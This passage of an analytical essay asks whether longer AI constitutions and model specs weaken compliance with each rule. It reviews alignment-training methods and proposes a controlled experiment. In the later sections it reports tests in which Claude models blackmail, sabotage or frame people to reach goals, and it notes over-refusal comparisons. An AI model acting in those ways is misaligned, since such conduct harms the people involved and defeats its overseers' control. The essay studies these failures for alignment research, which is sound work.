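2. A constitution acts on a model as a prompt does.
3. The added rules bring no offsetting benefit.

Therefore a longer constitution weakens each of its rules.

The argument would work with a weaker premise about benefits. Suppose a new section lowers compliance with an existing rule by I points through interference but raises it by B points, perhaps by making the rule's purpose clearer. The existing rule gets weaker whenever B < I, even if B is above zero. Benefits to other rules don't count toward B. A new section on teenagers might be worth losing a point of compliance with the pharmacy's overdose rule, but the overdose rule would still be a point weaker.

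### How many of a constitution's rules are inapplicable

The prompt experiments support the premise about prompts only for some models and some rules. Inapplicable rules hurt performance badly in the photograph experiment, lowered GPT-4o's score by about 3 points in RuleBench, and had no detectable effect in ordinary instruction files for coding agents.

A constitution also contains different material from those prompts, and much of it applies to nearly every request. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) asks the model to be honest and to weigh how likely and how severe a harm is, whether the person consented, and how vulnerable they may be. The instruction to weigh severity applies even to a question about aspirin, although there may be little to weigh. Text like this adds to load, which premise 1 does not address.

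The clearest examples of inapplicable rules in the document are its seven "hard constraints", because hardly any request meets their conditions. They forbid, for example, serious help with weapons that could cause mass casualties or with an attack on a power grid. Askell and Carlsmith mean them to decide only flagrant cases, which should make them easy to set aside when they don't apply. They also cannot conflict with one another, because a model can obey all seven at once by refusing.

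The Model Spec is closer to a rulebook. Guo and Wolfe picked out 225 clauses to test, and many of them presumably don't apply to a typical request. So the premise about prompts seems to fit OpenAI's document better than Anthropic's. But Anthropic's vaguer guidance may be harder to rule out, since it is easier to tell whether a request involves a damaged parcel than whether a user is vulnerable. If misjudging whether a rule applies causes interference, a few vague passages could cause as much of it as many precise rules.

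### Constitutions in the prompt

Whether a constitution acts like a prompt depends on how the developer uses it. The developer can put the text in the model's prompt, show it to another model that writes or grades training data, train the model to recall it while reasoning, or train the model on documents about it. Developers often combine these methods.

If the text is in the prompt, the premise is true by definition. Constitutions are long, so assistants probably don't often receive a whole one this way, but the models that grade assistants do receive whole documents. When Guo and Wolfe tested OpenAI's models, the grader, GPT-5 Thinking, read the entire Model Spec with each conversation.

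The grader also received a short note on what compliance meant in that conversation. In one test, a developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. According to the note, anything other than a single haiku is non-compliant. Guo and Wolfe write that the Model Spec should in theory be enough, but that these notes made the grading more accurate in practice. We would expect this if the grader had trouble finding the right clause among hundreds. However, the notes also interpret the clause, so they would help with vague wording even if the other clauses did not interfere. Giving the grader the relevant clause word for word, with no interpretation, would help to separate these two explanations.

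### Constitutions read by a model that writes or grades training data

The method that gave constitutions their name showed the model only one principle at a time. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer according to a principle, and rewrote it. The researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers according to a principle, and these comparisons trained a preference model that supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Each stage had 16 principles, and the researchers drew one at random for each rewrite and each comparison.

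The comparison prompts contained other principles because the worked examples had their own. Otherwise, there was little chance for one principle to interfere with another.

A long list could still weaken a specific principle under this method, because a random draw ignores relevance. Each request went through four rewrites, so the chance that a given principle came up at least once was

1 − (15/16)⁴ ≈ 23 percent

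If one of the 16 principles had been about overdoses, more than three quarters of the requests about overdoses would have gone through all four rewrites without it. With 160 principles, the chance that a request is rewritten under that principle even once falls to 2.5 percent. The argument's conclusion would then be true of specific rules, but because of too few training examples rather than interference, and the developer could fix that by choosing principles to suit each request.

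Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles and found no significant effect on how harmless the rewritten answers were. This is only weak evidence about longer constitutions, because many of the principles were near-duplicates about harm in general, and the score measured overall harmlessness rather than compliance with any one principle.

Two years later, in *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI sorted requests into safety categories and put the policy text for the matching category in the system prompt. Towards AI, a technology site, reports that this text covered the relevant category in full and summarised the others. A model then reasoned about the policy and answered. OpenAI deleted the policy from the prompt and trained on what remained.

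Later projects did much the same. *STAR-1* (2025) describes a dataset built on eight policies, one per category. GPT-4o assigned requests to categories, and DeepSeek-R1 answered about 41,000 requests with the matching policy in its prompt. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) also supplies only the relevant policies, and mentions that including every policy makes the input long.

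Choosing rules by category removes only the off-topic ones. For an overdose message, a medical advice category would leave out the rules about weapons and fraud but keep those about children's doses and expired medicine. In the experiments with prompts, models confused similar rules most. Choosing by category therefore keeps the text short but may prevent little of the interference.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer-grained method, which Anthropic used to build a set of conversations where users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas. Anthropic divided the constitution into small sections and had a model write scenarios for them. Claude drafted an answer to each scenario, then reread the conversation with only the relevant section in its prompt and rewrote the answer to fit that section. In a process like this, doubling the number of sections adds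 conversations but leaves each prompt about as long as before.

It is less clear how much text a model reads when it ranks answers. Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including conversations, answers and rankings, but doesn't specify this. In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), the hosts discuss the constitution's use in both supervised and reinforcement learning.

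How much the constitution-reading model's mistakes affect the model in training depends partly on whether it writes replies or grades them. Suppose interference makes the writing model put the poison-control number first in 88 percent of overdose replies instead of 96 percent (the invented figures from before). A model that imitates those replies will probably learn to do it about 88 percent of the time, unless someone filters out the bad ones. A grader's mistakes can matter less. If it prefers the wrong reply in 12 percent of comparisons, at random, the other 88 percent still favour giving the number first, and a model trained on thousands of comparisons may learn the rule almost perfectly. But if the grader is mostly wrong about users who "had a couple extra", training will teach the model that the rule doesn't cover them. The effect of extra rules therefore depends on whether they cause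 scattered mistakes or repeated ones, which existing measurements of interference don't distinguish.

### Constitutions recalled in reasoning

A model trained by deliberative alignment no longer has the policy in its prompt, but it can recall the relevant part as it reasons. In an example OpenAI published, the model o1 received a coded message asking how to take payments for a website that the police couldn't trace. It decoded the message, recalled that the policy disallows helping someone break the law, and refused.

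The model does the job of a selector when it recalls the relevant rule from training. The other rules are not in the prompt, so they cannot interfere there. But like any selector, the model can miss the right rule. A longer policy might make misses more common, because the model has more passages to mix up. Tests of memory for similar items in a prompt make this plausible, but their results may not carry over to text that a model learned in training.

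OpenAI reports that o1 resisted more attempts to trick it than GPT-4o did, while refusing fewer harmless requests. Both were finished products that differ in many ways besides their use of policies, so comparing them can't show what a longer policy would have done. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) tested models on 103 specifications for five kinds of task and found that having them reason about the specifications as they answered improved results by up to 11.89 percent. This suggests that deliberation helps, but again the length of the text did not vary.

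### Constitutions as training documents

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, which a language model had written to resemble ordinary text. The models learned the constitution's content better from these documents than from chats containing the same information. The researchers suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas chats mainly teach them how to use what they have already learned.

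Premise 2 is weakest for this use. When a customer writes to the pharmacy, the documents are not in the prompt, so they cannot draw attention away from anything in it. Extra sections could still do harm by taking a share of the training. If a developer doubles the number of sections but keeps the total number of documents fixed, each section gets half as many. Adding documents solves this but costs more.

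How well a model remembers each part of its constitution may matter. Among the experimental models, those that recalled the constitution more accurately also gave answers closer to it on open questions and blackmailed less in a test of misconduct. If a model remembers a longer constitution less completely after the same amount of training, its behaviour might suffer too. This is only a guess, because Kutasov and colleagues varied the amount of training but not the length of the constitution.

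Even a well-remembered constitution does not determine how the model behaves. The trained models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

### What the added text can contribute

The most direct objection to premise 3 is Anthropic's reason for writing a long constitution. Its earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles. Anthropic now holds that a model must understand why it should behave in a certain way to handle unforeseen situations. Askell and Carlsmith expect good judgment and a few well-explained rules to generalise better than many unexplained rules. They keep firm rules for cases where a mistake would be so harmful that predictability matters most, or where a model open to persuasion would encourage people to manipulate it.

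The length of Anthropic's document is a poor guide to how many rules it contains. A paragraph explaining why the pharmacy gives the poison-control number first makes the document longer without adding a condition to check. In the four-condition test, that paragraph would be closer to on-topic filler, and it might help the model recognise an overdose that the rule's wording doesn't quite describe.

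Askell and Carlsmith also describe how a rule might do harm in training. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when it didn't help, Claude might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. That would affect its behaviour on every subject. If they are right, an added rule can weaken others without the model ever confusing them, so the argument's conclusion could be true even though a constitution does not act like a prompt.

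OpenAI gives different reasons for a long document. It argues that a model needs more than intelligence to know which trade-offs to make between values, and that a written rule gives the public something definite to criticise. It writes the Model Spec mainly for people, whereas Anthropic writes mainly for Claude. The Model Spec has a small set of hard rules and many defaults that developers or users may change. Each has a level of authority, which determines which instruction the model follows when two conflict. The document also lists considerations for grey areas and gives short examples of good and bad answers, usually to requests close to a boundary.

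These are mostly benefits for the people who read and revise the document, so they don't answer the claim that each rule gets weaker. The examples near boundaries might answer it, since they could help a model tell neighbouring rules apart. Some rules also become unnecessary. The Model Spec once advised models to show their work before answering a hard calculation, but OpenAI notes that they now learn to do this through reinforcement learning.

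The best evidence that explanations help comes from Kutasov and colleagues. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often it did so, averaged over the three, after different kinds of further training.

| Further training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the model behaves well, 30 million tokens | 15% |
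| The same, but the model also reasons about its ethics and values | About 3% |
| The same with reasoning, 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The same advice without the rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

Examples of good behaviour alone did little, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding reasons helped much more. The advice worked as well as 28 times as much text about situations like those in the test, although in the advice the user faces the dilemma and the model only has to comment.

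In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AI systems that behave well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and the constitution does not directly mention the situations in the test, so text on other matters improved the model's behaviour there. In a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

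Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Misconduct fell faster when they added unneeded tools to the training prompts and made the system prompts more varied. Perhaps the model learned to behave well whatever surrounded the request. Because the system prompts changed too, the tools may not have caused the improvement, but the result counts against the assumption that irrelevant text can only do harm.

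None of this shows that a longer constitution is better than a shorter one, because no experiment trained one model on the whole document and another on part of it. The rewrite that took the advice data from 19 to about 1 percent also gave the model a second attempt at each answer, so some of the improvement may not be due to the constitution. These tests also measure serious misconduct, where a general change of character might be enough. Giving a poison-control number in the first sentence is a narrower habit, and understanding the reasons for it may help less.

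Alignment training does not always generalise this well. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on situations like those in the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail close to zero, but that in unfamiliar situations the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training. OpenAI warns that a model can do the right thing in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. The methods in *Teaching Claude Why* may not be typical, because the researchers singled them out for generalising well.

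Poor generalisation would limit both the harm and the benefit of extra sections. If training on a section about privacy changes only how the model handles privacy, the model will follow the rule about overdoses no better or worse than before. The three-premise argument and Anthropic's case for explanations both depend on the assumption that one part of a constitution affects how the model follows another.

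### Tests of individual rules

Several studies have checked, rule by rule, how well finished models follow their developers' documents. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's earlier constitution and 23 from Google's rules for its Sparrow chatbot, with 20 prompts for each statement. A judge saw one statement at a time, with examples, and decided whether the answer complied. With each developer's own model as both author and judge, Anthropic scored 82 percent, OpenAI 76 and Google 64.

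The longest list got the highest score and the shortest got the lowest, the opposite of what the argument predicts. But the models, the rules and the developers' training methods all differ, so the comparison is almost no evidence about the effect of length.

Scores for single statements are even harder to use. At 80 percent compliance, a score based on 20 prompts has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, more than twice the 8-point effect in the pharmacy example. Ahmed and colleagues also chose the prompts so that GPT-4.1's answers would range evenly from bad to good, so a rule that models rarely break in practice could still get a middling score. Some low scores reflect a rule's wording. For example, one statement in the Model Spec requires the assistant to offer only generic advice in an emergency, so the judges failed models that explained how to perform CPR.

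Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for flaws in the documents themselves. They generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, for example between telling an exciting story about teenage shoplifters and teaching a moral lesson. Twelve models, five of them from OpenAI, answered the requests. Three of the twelve (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3) then judged the OpenAI models' answers, including o3's own, with the complete Model Spec in the prompt.

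The five OpenAI models all broke the Model Spec in 0.7 percent of the cases where they disagreed least and in 9.7 percent of the cases where they disagreed most. When five quite different answers all fail, the problem is probably in the text. Zhang and colleagues did find principles that contradict each other in such cases. This is conflict rather than interference, but it is a real drawback of length. Each new rule can conflict with every existing one, so the number of possible conflicts grows roughly with the square of the number of rules.

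The judges agreed with one another only about 70 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principle. Some may also have come from interference among the rules, since each judge was given the whole document. The effects of that interference would then look like bad behaviour by the models under test.

Neither study could vary the length of the document, because both started from published texts and finished models. Cutting the judge's copy of the Model Spec in half would change the measurement but not the model, which has already been trained. The length of the training text is also uncertain, since OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the public version may leave out some details.

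Comparing successive models doesn't help much either. Guo and Wolfe found that compliance was 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The Model Spec grew over roughly the same period, so its growth did not prevent compliance from improving. But newer models are better at almost everything, and the older ones had trained on earlier versions of the rules. The test also had only 596 prompts for 225 clauses, fewer than three per clause, which is too few to detect a small loss on a particular rule.

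### The missing experiment

To find out whether a longer constitution weakens its rules, someone would have to train otherwise identical models on constitutions of different lengths. The constitutions would all share a core of perhaps twenty rules and differ only in the added text.

| Version | Text added to the core |
|---|---|
| Core only | None |
| Facts | Passages on the same subjects, without rules |
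| Off-topic rules | Rules about other subjects |
| On-topic rules | Rules on the same subjects, for other circumstances |
| Reasons | Explanations of the core rules |

The four longer versions should have the same length, and every model should get the same amount of training on the core. Otherwise a model might do worse only because it saw fewer examples of the core rules. The test would use new messages that each meet the condition of one core rule and of none of the added rules, and the prompt would not include a constitution. A model without any of this training would be the no-rule baseline.

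If the argument is right, the model trained with on-topic rules should follow the core less often than the one trained with facts. The version with reasons tests Anthropic's view, and a model trained on it might well follow the core more often than one trained on the core alone. Comparing only the core with one long constitution that mixes rules and reasons would be a mistake, because a loss from the rules and a gain from the reasons could cancel out.

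The experiment should also vary how the constitution is used in training. In half of the runs, the model that writes the training answers would read the whole document, and in the other half it would read only the section relevant to the request. If extra rules do harm only when that model reads the whole document, the harm arises while making the data, and a developer can keep a long constitution by showing the model only the relevant section. If they do harm in both cases, the problem is in what the trained model learns, and shortening the document may be the only remedy.

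Two training runs with identical data do not give identical models, so the experiment needs several runs of each version. Suppose runs of the same version vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the researchers want to detect a 3-point difference between versions. With the usual thresholds they need

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 3² ≈ 7

runs per version, or 70 for five versions and two ways of making the data. If each run used 3 million tokens, like the advice data in *Teaching Claude Why*, the total would be 210 million. That is a small amount of training by the standards of a large developer, and a university could afford it with a small open model.

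A harder problem is that models may already know the text. *Open Problems with Claude’s Constitution* points out that the document and discussion of it will spread through the training data of later models, with no clean way to filter it out. A model trained only on the core might therefore have learned the missing sections elsewhere. To avoid this, the researchers could invent a company with its own rules or start from a model that predates the text. For a similar reason, Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before the misconduct test became public.

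Anthropic already has two suitable documents, since the January 2026 constitution contains almost all of the earlier one. Training the same base model on each and testing the parts they share would give only a rough answer, because the newer text adds both rules and explanations. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan calls on developers to describe how they make models follow their documents and to report how well it works. Such a report could include a comparison like this.

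A smaller test would need no training. Claude could rewrite the same draft answers twice, once with only the relevant section of the constitution in its prompt and once with all 35,000 tokens of the constitution, and independent readers could judge which rewrites follow that section better. This would measure interference at the rewriting step, which made the most difference to the advice data.
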